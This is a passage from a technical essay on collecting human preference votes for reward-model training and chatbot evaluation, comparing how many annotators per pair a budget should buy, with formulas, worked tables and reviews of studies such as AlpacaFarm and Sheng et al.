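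- In 25 cases, the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, as with the greeting. They call these non-attitudes.
- In 14, people seemed to construct a preference on the spot. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced one time and evasive the next.
- Four looked like failures of the task, such as careless reading.
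- One looked like a genuine view that hadn't fully settled.

The 25 non-attitudes are 57 percent of the inconsistent ratings that the team classified, not of all ratings, so they don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The team also classified cases partly by their content, so it's unsurprising that every inconsistency about generic content counted as a non-attitude.

Where a preference really is absent, more votes are a waste of money, and a majority label is misleading.

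Training can arguably tolerate such votes. If people without a preference split evenly, the Bradley-Terry formula correctly gives the two responses about the same score. If someone picks A in 75 percent of contexts and B in the rest, the formula can represent that as a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, but they object that it fails when the variation has a direction.

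The evidence comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were. The less consistent half of annotators gave scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. This is a problem for the reply, but part of the effect may come from the rating scale, which has a ceiling that pairwise votes lack. Someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so high scores and consistency would go together even if everyone were equally careful.

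Votes from indifferent annotators can still favour one kind of response for other reasons. Randomizing the order of responses doesn't correct a bias towards something in the responses themselves. If annotators who don't care which answer wins still pick the longer one 70 percent of the time, a reward model will learn a score difference of about 0.85 (the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3) in favour of length. AlpacaFarm's public data allows a rough check, because its "slightly better" votes probably include most of the cases where annotators had no real preference. If those votes favour the longer answer as strongly as the rest do, indifferent annotators probably don't split evenly, and the reply fails for length.

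## How many annotators per pair for training data

AlpacaFarm spent $3,000 on 10,000 training votes, one on each of 10,000 pairs. The same money could have paid for three votes on each of 3,333 pairs, or five on each of 2,000. More votes per pair make the labels more accurate, but give the reward model fewer examples to learn from.

### A budget of 10,000 votes

To compare these options, we need to know how much damage a wrong label does. If 26 of every 100 labels are wrong, they cancel out 26 correct ones and leave a net signal of 48. Random variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so a signal half as strong needs four times as many labels. A standard approximation is therefore that useful information grows with

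$$N(1-2e)^2$$

where *N* is the number of pairs and *e* is the error rate of their labels. The result is roughly the number of error-free labels that would be equally useful. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, use a bound from learning theory that contains the same factor.

The table starts from the earlier estimate that one AlpacaFarm annotator picks the more popular response 74 percent of the time.

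| How the project spends 10,000 votes | Labelled pairs | Label accuracy | Equivalent error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per pair | 10,000 | 74% | 2,300 |
| Two votes, and a third only if they differ | 4,193 | 83% | 1,850 |
| Three votes, majority label | 3,333 | 83% | 1,470 |
| Five votes, majority label | 2,000 | 89% | 1,190 |
| Three votes, keeping only unanimous pairs | 1,409 | 96% | 1,180 |

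For a fixed number of votes, collecting one vote per pair is clearly better than taking the majority of three. At any annotator accuracy above chance, not only 74 percent, the majority labels give at most three quarters as much information as the single votes. Training on all three votes instead of the majority label would recover part of the loss.

The second row skips the third annotator when the first two agree, as Lin and colleagues did in their experiments, because a third vote can't change the majority. The last row follows *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, which recommends using three annotators per pair and discarding pairs with less than 70 percent agreement. A two-to-one split is 67 percent agreement, so only unanimous pairs are kept. Their labels are very accurate, but the project discards 58 percent of the pairs it paid for.

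The formula makes several assumptions:

- Every pair has a better response, and annotators miss it independently and equally often on all pairs.
- New pairs never run out, and each one teaches the reward model as much as the last.
- Writing prompts and generating responses costs nothing.
- The reward model learns patterns across pairs instead of memorizing individual labels.

The first assumption is false for real datasets, but dropping it would mostly strengthen the case for using one annotator per pair, because majority voting corrects fewer errors when annotators share a bias.

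In OpenAI's summarization project, the majority vote of three annotators agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a single annotator. This increases the net signal (agreement minus disagreement) from 44 to 54 percentage points, which makes each pair about 1.5 times as informative but costs three times as much. The researchers made errors too, but if those were independent of the annotators' errors, they weakened both signals by the same proportion and don't affect the 1.5 ratio.

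### When repeated votes win

The assumption that pairs are free matters most. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) separates the cost of obtaining an example from the cost of labelling it. If producing a pair costs as much as *c* votes, a pair with *K* votes costs as much as *c* + *K* votes. Three votes per pair are better than one when *c* is above about 1.2, or 35 cents at AlpacaFarm's 30 cents a vote. If the project buys the third vote only when the first two differ, the threshold falls to about 15 cents. Five votes are better than three when producing a pair costs more than about 83 cents.

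Sheng and colleagues tested a case well above these thresholds. They simulated annotators who were right 60 percent of the time and made each example cost three times as much as a label. Training on the majority vote of five labels produced a more accurate model than training on single labels on 11 of 12 datasets, and the two were tied on the other.

AlpacaFarm was far below the thresholds, since its instructions already existed and a small model wrote the responses. A project that pays experts to write difficult prompts may be above them. But if expert votes cost $3 each, a pair would have to cost more than about $3.50 for three votes to be better than one. The project can also create new pairs at almost no cost by generating more responses to a prompt it has already paid for.

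Collecting repeated votes on the same examples can work better than labeling new ones, even when new examples are free. In one of Sheng and colleagues' tests, on a dataset about mushrooms, more labels for the same examples worked better when they started with 100 examples and annotators were right 60 percent of the time. New examples worked better when they started with 50 examples and annotators were right 80 percent of the time.

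The formula would have favoured new examples in both cases. It probably failed in the first because Sheng and colleagues trained decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions and can memorize wrong labels. Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that learns which ages count as "senior citizen". If the program can only choose a single cutoff, a few wrong labels hardly move that cutoff, but if it can divide the ages into any number of ranges, it may create a separate range for each wrong label.

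Their simulations support this explanation. With 500 votes and annotators who were right 75 percent of the time, simple linear classifiers did best with single labels, while decision trees did better with repeated ones. For decision trees, single labels overtook repeated ones at around 60,000 votes, or at about 4,000 when annotators were right only 55 percent of the time. The switch came earlier with the less accurate annotators because a majority of three of them is right only 57 percent of the time, so repetition improves the labels very little.

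A reward model is a large neural network and can memorize labels. Developers limit this by training on each vote only once, as OpenAI did in its summarization project. The figure of 60,000 therefore doesn't apply to reward models, but it shows that 10,000 votes may be too few for the formula to be reliable.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) tested neural networks, though on images. It also showed how to estimate annotators' reliability without repeated labels. The method trains a model on the single labels, counts how often each annotator disagrees with the model's predictions, and retrains with more weight on the reliable annotators' labels. A person who clicks at random will disagree with the model more often than a careful one, but someone with unusual tastes would also look unreliable. AlpacaFarm had enough data to try this method, with about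 700 votes per person.

They proved that labelling each example once is the best use of a budget if annotators are right at least 82.5 percent of the time. AlpacaFarm's accuracy of 74 percent is below that. At 74 percent, their upper limit on the model's error is about 18 percent lower with three votes per example than with one. But the actual error can be far below an upper limit, and in their experiments single labels worked better even at much lower accuracies.

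One experiment used labels from real annotators, who had marked the objects in photographs. With a total of 35,000 annotations, Khetan and colleagues got the best results by using one per photograph. In another experiment, four fifths of the simulated annotators labelled at random. One label per image still worked best with the new method, but a standard method that relies on overlapping labels improved as the number per image rose from one to five. Repetition is therefore more useful when a project has some very bad annotators and no other way to find them. AlpacaFarm's entry test had already removed most such annotators.

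A project can also choose which examples to label again. Sheng and colleagues compared several ways of choosing them, using annotators who were right 60 percent of the time. Spreading the extra labels evenly gave an average accuracy of 73.7 percent over the 12 datasets. Choosing examples where both the existing labels and the model's prediction were uncertain gave 79.5 percent.

Relabeling the examples whose existing labels were most evenly divided worked badly in the long run. It used most of the labeling budget on a few examples and never relabeled those whose first labels were unanimous but wrong. The rule has another weakness for preferences, because an even split may mean people have no preference to discover.

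*ActiveLab* (2023) tested a method that decides at each step whether to relabel an old example or label a new one. The method did at least as well as labelling only new examples, and its advantage grew with the error rate. *ActiveLab* concludes that relabelling appears vital when more than 20 percent of labels are wrong, which would include AlpacaFarm's 26 percent. However, the two strategies used different rules to choose examples, and the experiment had only 1,500 unlabelled examples to draw on, so the conclusion is weaker for a project that can keep generating new pairs.

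### What developers have done

Stiennon and colleagues knew that three votes gave more reliable labels, but they usually collected one per comparison so they could label more pairs. Ouyang and colleagues did the same for InstructGPT, citing cost. They list this as a limitation because repeated votes could have shown where annotators disagreed, and therefore where a single model was unlikely to suit everyone. They add that following the average preference may be wrong in such cases, for example when a text mainly affects a minority group. The budget formula omits this benefit because it treats every minority vote as an error.

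Nvidia's HelpSteer projects used three to five annotators for each response or pair. HelpSteer3-Preference required at least 121,000 votes, enough to label three times as many pairs with one vote each. Collecting several votes per pair let the team filter its data by agreement, which is impossible with single votes.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to handle sensitive information, falls in between, with a median of two annotators per training prompt and three per test prompt. Annotators also describe what each response leaked or left out, so a second person may notice a leak that the first one missed. That is a better reason to add a second annotator than the extra vote, since two votes can't settle a disagreement.

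Single votes still seem to be normal for training. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann and colleagues trained on one randomly chosen vote per pair from MultiPref, which has four, to imitate typical data collection, and tested against majority labels. The same dataset could test more directly whether a fixed number of votes should go to more pairs or to more votes per pair. One reward model could train on a single vote from every training pair and another on all four votes from a quarter of them, with both tested on majority labels for other pairs.

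*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) made a similar comparison for search systems. With a fixed number of labels, finding one relevant passage for every query produced better top results than finding two, three or four passages for fewer queries. This is only indirect support for spreading a budget widely, because the extra labels were for different passages, not repeat judgments of the same one.

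More pairs don't always help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a starting set brought almost no improvement. After careful curation, 290,000 pairs were enough for a small reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which was much larger. Many of the uncurated labels probably had the same systematic faults, or many of the pairs taught the model nothing new, since 12 million extra labels with only random errors should have helped a great deal. Having more people with the same biases judge the same pairs would fix neither problem.

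### Dropping weak votes

Stiennon and colleagues report that leaving out low-confidence votes or weaker annotators, which might cost less than buying more votes, generally made the reward model less accurate.

The formula suggests why. Suppose half of 10,000 votes are right 80 percent of the time and the other half 65 percent. The stronger half alone is worth 1,800 error-free labels. All 10,000 are right 72.5 percent of the time on average and are worth about 2,030, so the project gains by keeping the weaker votes. It would gain more by weighting the votes according to their reliability.

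If the stronger half of annotators is right 80 percent of the time, adding an equal number of weaker votes at full weight helps only if those votes are right more than about 62 percent of the time. Below that, they do more harm than good. Random clicking falls well below this threshold, which is consistent with OpenAI's practice of firing the worst annotators but keeping the votes of those who were merely below average.

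The calculation assumes that the errors in weak votes are random. If annotators with low confidence default to the longer response, their errors all push the reward model to favor longer responses, and keeping their votes could do harm even when those votes are right 65 percent of the time. A project can check by training with and without the weak votes and testing both reward models on pairs where the shorter response won a clear majority.

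### Experiments with label noise

Dubois and colleagues tested how random errors affect training by flipping 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 percent of AI annotators' votes. They trained reward models on the resulting data and used each model for best-of-n sampling. Over-optimization appeared at 25 percent and generally worsened with more flipping. In a related test, a varied pool of 13 AI annotators produced no over-optimization without random flips, while a single GPT-4 annotator with random flips did. Random errors therefore seem to have contributed more to over-optimization than differences between annotators.

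By the formula, flipping a quarter of 10,000 votes leaves as much information as 2,500 unflipped votes. The experiment kept the number of pairs fixed, so it doesn't show whether the reward model performed worse because a quarter of its labels were wrong or because it had too little information. Training on 2,500 unflipped votes would help distinguish these explanations.

If three annotators each have a 25 percent chance of randomly flipping their label, the majority is wrong 16 percent of the time, which is below the 17.5 percent at which over-optimization didn't appear. Three votes on fewer pairs could therefore be better than the formula suggests if over-optimization depends mainly on the error rate, but single votes remain the better choice if it depends on total information.

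Dubois and colleagues also had people judge models trained on different kinds of votes. PPO training on human votes raised the win rate from 44 to 55 percent. Training on consistent GPT-4 votes raised it to 50 percent, while training on the noisy AI votes left it at 43 percent. However, the two sets of AI votes also came from different annotators.

Human votes worked best even though they were far less consistent than GPT-4's. A human vote differed from the majority of three others 35 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for GPT-4 and 43 percent for the noisy AI pool. GPT-4 was consistent partly because it repeated its own preferences, which did not always match those of the people who judged the result.

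In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) varied both the error rate and the number of votes. They used existing reward models to simulate annotators and treated those models' scores as the true quality. The simulated annotators made more errors when two responses had similar scores, which is more realistic than flipping votes at random. They judged each new reward model by how much the answers improved when it chose the best of 500.

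Raising the error rate from 5 to 38 percent with 40,000 votes shrank the gains. By the formula, 40,000 votes with 38 percent errors are worth about 2,300 error-free labels, as are AlpacaFarm's 10,000 votes with 26 percent errors. A separate test used 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 votes with the annotators' ability fixed.

They also compared the usual Bradley-Terry reward model with a simpler classifier that looks at each response separately and predicts whether it won its comparison. The Bradley-Terry model did better only when fewer than about 10 percent of votes were wrong. The classifier was less affected by errors and improved more steadily as votes increased. If this holds for human votes, a project with 26 percent errors could benefit from changing its training method before paying for a second vote on any pair. But the simulated annotators had no shared bias beyond the scores that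 defined the right answer, so the result doesn't show how either model would handle a shared preference for longer responses.

### A mixed design

Single votes on every pair leave a project unable to measure agreement. A small cross-annotated subset solves this at a modest cost. At 30 cents a vote, AlpacaFarm could have divided its $3,000 like this:

| Part of the training data | Pairs | Votes per pair | Votes | Cost |
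|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen cross-annotated subset | 500 | 4 | 2,000 | $600 |
| All other pairs | 8,000 | 1 | 8,000 | $2,400 |
| Total | 8,500 | | 10,000 | $3,000 |

If the project trains on majority labels for the subset, breaking ties at random, the whole dataset is worth about 2,060 error-free labels. That is 10 percent less than with single votes throughout, but 40 percent more than with three votes on every pair. If the project instead uses the 500 pairs only to test the reward model, the remaining votes are worth about 1,840.

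In return, the project can estimate its pairwise agreement rate with a standard error of a little over one percentage point. It also gets around 130 overlapping votes from each of 15 annotators, enough to spot someone who clicks at random. The share of unanimous pairs indicates whether disagreement comes mainly from random errors (about 30 percent unanimous) or from evenly split pairs (about 40 percent). With 500 pairs, that share has a standard error of about two points, small enough to distinguish the two cases.

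If the count is near 40 percent, extra votes would mostly go to pairs without a clear winner, so the remaining money is better spent on new pairs. If it is near 30 percent, extra votes would correct real errors, but they are worth buying only when new pairs are expensive or scarce.

The project should therefore collect the subset first. If annotators agree on barely more than half of the votes, the project can rewrite the guidelines or choose different pairs while it still has $2,400 to spend.

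## How many annotators per pair for evaluation

A reward model learns from individual labels, whereas an evaluation averages votes into a win rate, so many of the individual annotators' mistakes cancel out. A project can therefore compare choices of N and K by the standard error of the resulting win rate.

### Variation between prompts and between annotators

On any prompt, some share *q* of all potential annotators would prefer the new system's answer to the reference system's. The true win rate *w* is the average of *q* over all the prompts that users might write. An estimate can miss *w* because the project happened to pick prompts that suit the new system, or because the people who judged a prompt happened to like the new system's answer more than most people would. With N randomly chosen prompts and K votes on each, the standard error is

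$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{NK}}$$

Here σ²ₚ is the variance of *q* between prompts, and σ²ₐ is the average over prompts of *q*(1 − *q*), the variance of a single vote on a given prompt. Adding prompts shrinks both terms, but adding votes on the same prompts shrinks only the second. If the total number of votes is fixed, the second term is fixed too, so the error is smallest with one vote per prompt.

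Suppose two systems are equally good overall. 74 percent of people prefer the new system on half the prompts and 26 percent do on the other half, in line with the earlier estimate for AlpacaFarm's annotators. Every *q* is then 0.24 away from the average of 0.5, so σ²ₚ is 0.24², or 0.0576, and σ²ₐ is 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.1924.

| Prompts (N) | Votes per prompt (K) | Total votes | Cost at 30 cents a vote | Standard error |
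|---|---|---|---|---|
| 805 | 1 | 805 | $242 | 1.8 points |
| 201 | 4 | 804 | $241 | 2.3 points |
| 3,220 | 1 | 3,220 | $966 | 0.9 points |
| 805 | 4 | 3,220 | $966 | 1.1 points |
| 805 | Unlimited | | | 0.8 points |

The 804 votes in the second row are as informative as about 475 single votes on different prompts, so the project wastes around 40 percent of its money.

AlpacaFarm used the design in the first row. With single votes, the formula simplifies to the square root of *w*(1 − *w*)/N, which matches the errors Dubois and colleagues report: 1.7 points for PPO at 55.1 percent, 1.6 for GPT-4 at 69.8 percent, and 0.9 for the original LLaMA model at 6.5 percent.

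These errors are small enough to show that PPO training helped, since it raised the win rate by almost 11 points. The PPO model's win rate was also 2.2 points higher than ChatGPT's, but that difference has a standard error of about 2.5 if the two errors are independent, so it doesn't show that the PPO model was better. When two systems are close in quality, comparing each with a common reference takes about four times as many votes as comparing them directly with the same precision. A common reference is still practical for 22 models, because comparing every pair directly would take 231 match-ups.

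As with training data, repeated votes make sense when new prompts are expensive. If *c* is again the cost of a new pair in votes, the best number of votes per prompt is about

$$K = \sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_P^2}}$$

In the example above, two votes per prompt are better than one if a new prompt costs more than about 18 cents. At $1.50 per prompt, four votes are best.

They also make sense when a developer cares only about results on a fixed test set. If that set is the 805 prompts, choosing them causes no sampling error, so the first term disappears and the standard error is 1.5 points with one vote per prompt and 0.8 with four. However, a system that wins on those prompts may not win on others.

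### Small groups of annotators

The formula treats every vote on a prompt as coming from a new person. AlpacaFarm had about 15 annotators, and someone who likes long answers will bring that taste to every prompt. Each person has a personal win rate, the share of all prompts on which they would prefer the new system. If these personal win rates have a standard deviation of τ, and *J* people share the work equally, the error becomes

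$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{NK} + \frac{\tau^2}{J}}$$

More prompts or more votes from the same people don't reduce the last term. If τ is 5 points, 15 people contribute an error of 1.3 points. That raises the total error for 805 single votes from 1.8 to 2.2 points, and for 3,220 single votes from 0.9 to 1.6. Without new annotators, the total error can't fall below 1.3 points, whatever the budget.

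The 5 points are only an illustration, and a single evaluation can't measure τ well. When 15 people share 805 votes, each casts about 54, so the win rate from one person's votes has a standard error of about 7 points. Each person averaged nearly 1,200 votes across all 17,701 of AlpacaFarm's evaluation votes. That would be enough to measure differences of 5 points if everyone judged a similar mix of systems.

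Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested what happens when an analysis ignores who cast which vote. One of their datasets, DICES, contains 350 chatbot conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people. They repeatedly sampled these ratings, either picking new people for each conversation or picking one group for each sample and keeping it for every conversation. They then checked whether they could use the ratings to distinguish a simulated model that answers as people do from a worse one with some of its answers randomized.

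With 30 percent of the worse model's answers randomized, 5,000 ratings were enough for a significant difference in accuracy, with a p-value of 0.045 for a fixed group of raters and 0.019 when the analysis ignored rater identities. With 20 percent randomized, 25,000 ratings were enough when the analysis ignored identities, but even 50,000 were not enough for a fixed group. In a dataset of toxic comments, where the same people had rated whole batches of 20, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 when the analysis ignored identities to 2,500 for a fixed group. The fivefold increase is approximate because the team tested only a few budget sizes and the fixed-group analysis also sampled comments in batches.

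Pandita and colleagues recommend considering more annotators per item, but their DICES results are better evidence for a larger pool of annotators. In the fixed-group version, everyone in the group rates every conversation, so the number of ratings per conversation equals the size of the pool. A project can enlarge the pool without collecting more ratings per prompt by giving different prompts to different people. If 805 annotators cast one vote each, the last term in the formula would fall to 0.2 points with K still at 1.

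### Who judges which system

Differences between annotators can also distort a comparison when different people judge different systems. For example, Ana might prefer new systems to the reference 60 percent of the time, and Ben 50 percent. If Ana judges system A and Ben judges system B, A looks 10 percentage points better even if the two systems are equally good. If each annotator instead judges both systems on half of the prompts, both systems get 55 percent.

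In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in machine translation. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, and a formula turned the errors into scores. Three translators rated every system's version of each of 181 documents, producing almost 140,000 ratings in all. The team used these ratings to simulate many smaller studies and counted how often a repeat study preserved the direction of every significant difference in the original.

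Having the same translator rate every system's version of a document made the rankings much more stable than assigning the work without restrictions. For German, it roughly doubled the stability score. Giving each translator the same number of outputs from every system, but from different documents, also helped, though usually less. Translators therefore seem to differ both in how strict they are overall and in how they react to particular documents.

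In AlpacaFarm's design, this would mean one person compares all 22 models with Davinci003 on a given prompt. An annotator who misunderstands the prompt will misjudge all the models, but no model gains from having a more lenient annotator. The drawback is that the annotator must read the same reference answer up to 22 times.

Showing several answers together can reduce how much annotators have to read. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored English-to-Japanese translations one, two, three or four at a time. With three at a time, the average time per passage fell 31 percent, from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average gap between two people's scores for the same passage fell from 20 to 17 points on a 100-point scale.

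But the quality gains were uneven, and screens with two or four translations gave slightly less stable rankings than screens with one. Pairwise annotators already see two answers, so adding more would save them less time. Going from two translations to three saved only 1.7 seconds per passage. A stronger translation on the screen slightly lowered the scores of the others, but Zouhar and colleagues judged the effect negligible in practice.

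Riley and colleagues recommend giving everyone an equal share of the work, and their German results support this, but their Chinese results favoured very unequal shares. The Chinese raters agreed more closely than the German raters on the overall ranking of systems, but less closely on individual documents. When a few Chinese raters did most of the work, the study therefore tended to reach the same ranking whichever raters they were, while dividing the documents among more people added variation. The team attributes this to excessive noise and suggests clearer guidelines and training. Equal shares are still the safer default for preference votes, since they keep τ²/*J* as small as possible for a given number of people. Websites that let people take as many tasks as they like, such as Mechanical Turk, tend to produce unequal shares unless the project sets a limit.

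### Why some studies recommend ten or more annotators

Riley and colleagues also compared rating a set of documents once with rating half as many documents twice. Single ratings consistently gave more stable rankings, as the error formula predicts. They warn that this may not apply to non-experts or to more than three ratings per item. By the formula, noisier annotators would narrow the advantage of single votes but not reverse it, as long as prompts are free and the result averages independent votes.

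Other research seems to support using more annotators. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that 5 to 10 responses per item are too few for many common metrics, and they suggest that as many as 100 could help. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Forest vs Tree* that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if a project divides them well, almost always with more than ten per item. Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, that the usual three to five raters are insufficient.

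Both studies used simulations fitted to real ratings, mostly of toxic or offensive text. In these simulations, people rate each item. Model A gives answers with the same probabilities as people do, and model B matches those probabilities less accurately. The evaluation succeeds if it shows that A is significantly closer to people than B.

The best number of ratings depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness. Accuracy measures whether a model's most common answer matches people's most common answer. Total variation compares the full distribution of answers, so a model that labels a comment toxic half the time is wrong if 90 percent of people call it toxic. The table shows the smallest budget at which *Forest vs Tree* found a significant difference, and the best number of ratings per item at that budget.

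| Ratings | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensive text, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible answers | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
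| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible answers | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

Total variation needs many ratings per item because its sampling errors don't cancel across items. Suppose 74 percent of people would answer yes to a question, and a model also answers yes 74 percent of the time. If we compare one person's answer with one of the model's, they differ 38 percent of the time, even though the rates match. With 100 answers from each side, the two percentages still differ by about 5 points on average. Adding more questions doesn't remove these gaps, because each gap counts as an error whichever side is higher.

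In a win rate, an extra vote for one system on one prompt can offset an extra vote for the other system on another prompt. Estimating the win rate doesn't require knowing how opinion splits on any particular prompt, so one vote per prompt is enough. This explains most of the apparent conflict. Korn and Welty themselves say that more items generally help more than more raters when the goal is to match the majority.

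The best number of ratings per item depends on more than the metric. With 12 possible answers, accuracy also worked best with 100 ratings per item, probably because a few ratings often fail to reveal the most common answer. This exception is unlikely to matter for pairwise votes, because they have only two options. Another metric, Wins, counts the items on which one model's answers are closer to people's than the other's. It is not a win rate, because it compares each model with a set of human answers instead of using people's preferences between the models' answers. Wins did better with more items in Homan and colleagues' simulations, but *Forest vs Tree* found that the best number of ratings per item ranged from 1 to 80.

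The simulations also gave each model as many answers per item as there were human ratings, so part of the benefit of more ratings came from measuring the models more precisely. A project comparing two fixed chatbot answers doesn't get that benefit from hiring more annotators.

The 1,000-rating figure is optimistic for a typical comparison too. It comes from tests in which noise made up 30 percent of model B's answer probabilities, and it applies only to the best metric for each dataset. Homan and colleagues found that one common metric needed at least 25 raters on each of 1,000 items, and they mention totals of 25,000 to 50,000 ratings. Both studies also treated ratings as anonymous, so they left out the error that comes from using a small pool of raters.

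None of these three studies used pairwise preferences between chatbot answers as its main data, so the error formula is a better guide for win rates than any number of raters they recommend.

### One hundred annotators on each pair

*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) collected a very large number of votes on a few pairs to compare AI-written answers with answers that people had posted on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. One hundred university students each judged all 400 pairs, choosing the answer they would prefer to like or endorse.

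AI answers produced with the team's own method for removing unnecessary explanation won 67.4 percent of 132 of these pairs by majority vote, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 59.0 to 74.8 percent. The interval is almost 16 points wide despite 13,200 votes, because each pair's majority counts as one result. If annotators were interchangeable, the same number of votes, each on a different pair, would have given an interval less than 2 points wide. The study's 40,000 preference votes weren't enough to clearly separate this method from a simpler one that won 63.4 percent.

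Kappa shows how little the repeated votes added. If a project labels votes by system instead of by screen position, kappa is approximately the share of a single vote's variance that comes from differences between prompts. Compared with a single vote per prompt, K votes per prompt multiply the standard error by

$$\sqrt{\kappa + \frac{1-\kappa}{K}}$$

The students' kappa on the 132 pairs was 0.727. By this formula, one vote per pair would have given a standard error about 17 percent larger than 100 votes did, and five votes would have made it about 3 percent larger. These figures are for the average share of votes, which the study didn't report, but the majority result is no more precise. In the AlpacaFarm example, kappa is 0.23, so repeated votes reduce the error more, although new prompts still reduce it faster.

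The 100 votes on each pair do show how opinion splits, with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, and they limit the effect of any one student's taste. But all the students came from one university, and adding more of them wouldn't show whether other people share their preferences.

### Choosing N and K from a pilot

Before choosing K, a project has to know how small a difference it wants to detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studied pairwise votes from Chatbot Arena and other sources and gives the rule

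$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

where *n* is the number of independent votes and δ is the distance between the win rate and 50 percent. This many votes gives a 90 percent chance of a significant result at the usual 5 percent level. A win rate of 55 percent takes about 1,050 votes and one of 52 percent about 6,600. AlpacaFarm's 805 votes were enough for a win rate of about 56 percent. Among the pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes in Chatbot Arena, 17.6 percent had win rates between 40 and 60 percent, so they needed at least 263 votes and often many more.

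Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes, but it is safer to set δ to the smallest difference that would change the project's decision and use the pilot to measure agreement. In one example, a win rate of 56 percent in a pilot of 50 votes leads to a requirement of 731 votes. A win rate estimated from 50 votes has a standard error of 7 points, so the true rate could easily be 51 percent, which would require about 26,000 votes, or 63 percent, which would require about 160.

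Some projects try to need fewer votes by choosing prompts on which the systems' answers differ most. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) ranked prompts by how much the probabilities behind two models' answers differed. Among the top 20 percent, ties were up to 54 percent less common than in a random sample. Choosing prompts this way finds clear winners faster, but it changes what the win rate means. If half of all prompts end in ties and a system wins 60 percent of the rest, its win rate is 55 percent with ties counted as half a win, but 60 percent if the tied prompts are left out. The selected prompts help show which system is better, but a random sample is needed to estimate how often users would prefer it.

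For a win rate on typical prompts, a project could proceed as follows:

1. Choose δ, the smallest difference worth detecting.
2. Collect four votes on each of 100 randomly chosen prompts, using people from the same pool as the main study. This costs $120 at 30 cents a vote.
3. Calculate the win rate *w* and the pairwise agreement *P*. The annotator variance σ²ₐ is (1 − *P*)/2, and the prompt variance σ²ₚ is *w*(1 − *w*) − σ²ₐ.
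4. Estimate *c*, the cost of a new prompt in votes, and calculate K from the earlier formula. Round it to a whole number, with a minimum of one.
5. Set N to 10.5 × (σ²ₚ + σ²ₐ/K)/δ².
6. Divide the prompts equally among as many screened annotators as possible, and have each person judge every system on the prompts they receive.

If the pilot gives a win rate of 50 percent and agreement of 61.5 percent, the two variances are close to those in the first example. With a δ of 5 points and nearly free prompts, the project needs one vote on each of 1,050 prompts, which costs $315. If each prompt costs $1.50, four votes on each of about 444 prompts cost roughly $1,200, compared with $1,890 for single votes. The pilot's estimate of agreement has a standard error of about 2.6 points, but an error of that size would at most change the best K from four to five.

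The calculation in step 5 leaves out the error from using a small pool of annotators. If win rates vary by 5 points between annotators, the smallest difference the study can reliably detect rises from 5 points to about 6.5 with 15 annotators, or about 5.5 with 50. Each of the 50 would cast only 21 votes, too few to identify a careless annotator during the study, so screening beforehand matters more with a larger pool.

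## Combining votes when annotators disagree

A project that collects several votes on a pair has to turn them into training data for a reward model. Suppose four people judge two pairs. On the first pair they vote A, A, A, B, and on the second A, A, B, B. Both splits are common. If each annotator picks the more popular response 74 percent of the time, as in the earlier estimate for AlpacaFarm, 47 percent of pairs split three to one and 22 percent split evenly.

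### Hard and soft labels

A majority label records the first pair as a win for A, as if all four people had agreed. The second pair has no majority, so the project must break the tie at random or drop the pair. A soft label keeps the share of votes for A, which is 0.75 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second.

Both kinds of label fit into the Bradley-Terry loss. If *s* is the label and *d* is the reward gap (A's score minus B's), the loss is

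$$\text{loss} = -s\log\sigma(d) - (1-s)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

For a hard label, *s* is 1 or 0 and one of the two terms disappears. The slope of the loss is σ(*d*) − *s*, so training widens the gap while the predicted share of votes for A is below the label, and narrows it when the prediction is above. The two are equal at

$$d = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

That gives a gap of 1.10 for the first pair and 0 for the second. With a hard label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so only the other pairs or the end of training limit the gap. At a gap of 2, the model predicts that 88 percent of people prefer A. The hard label still pushes the gap up, while the soft label of 0.75 pushes it down about equally hard.

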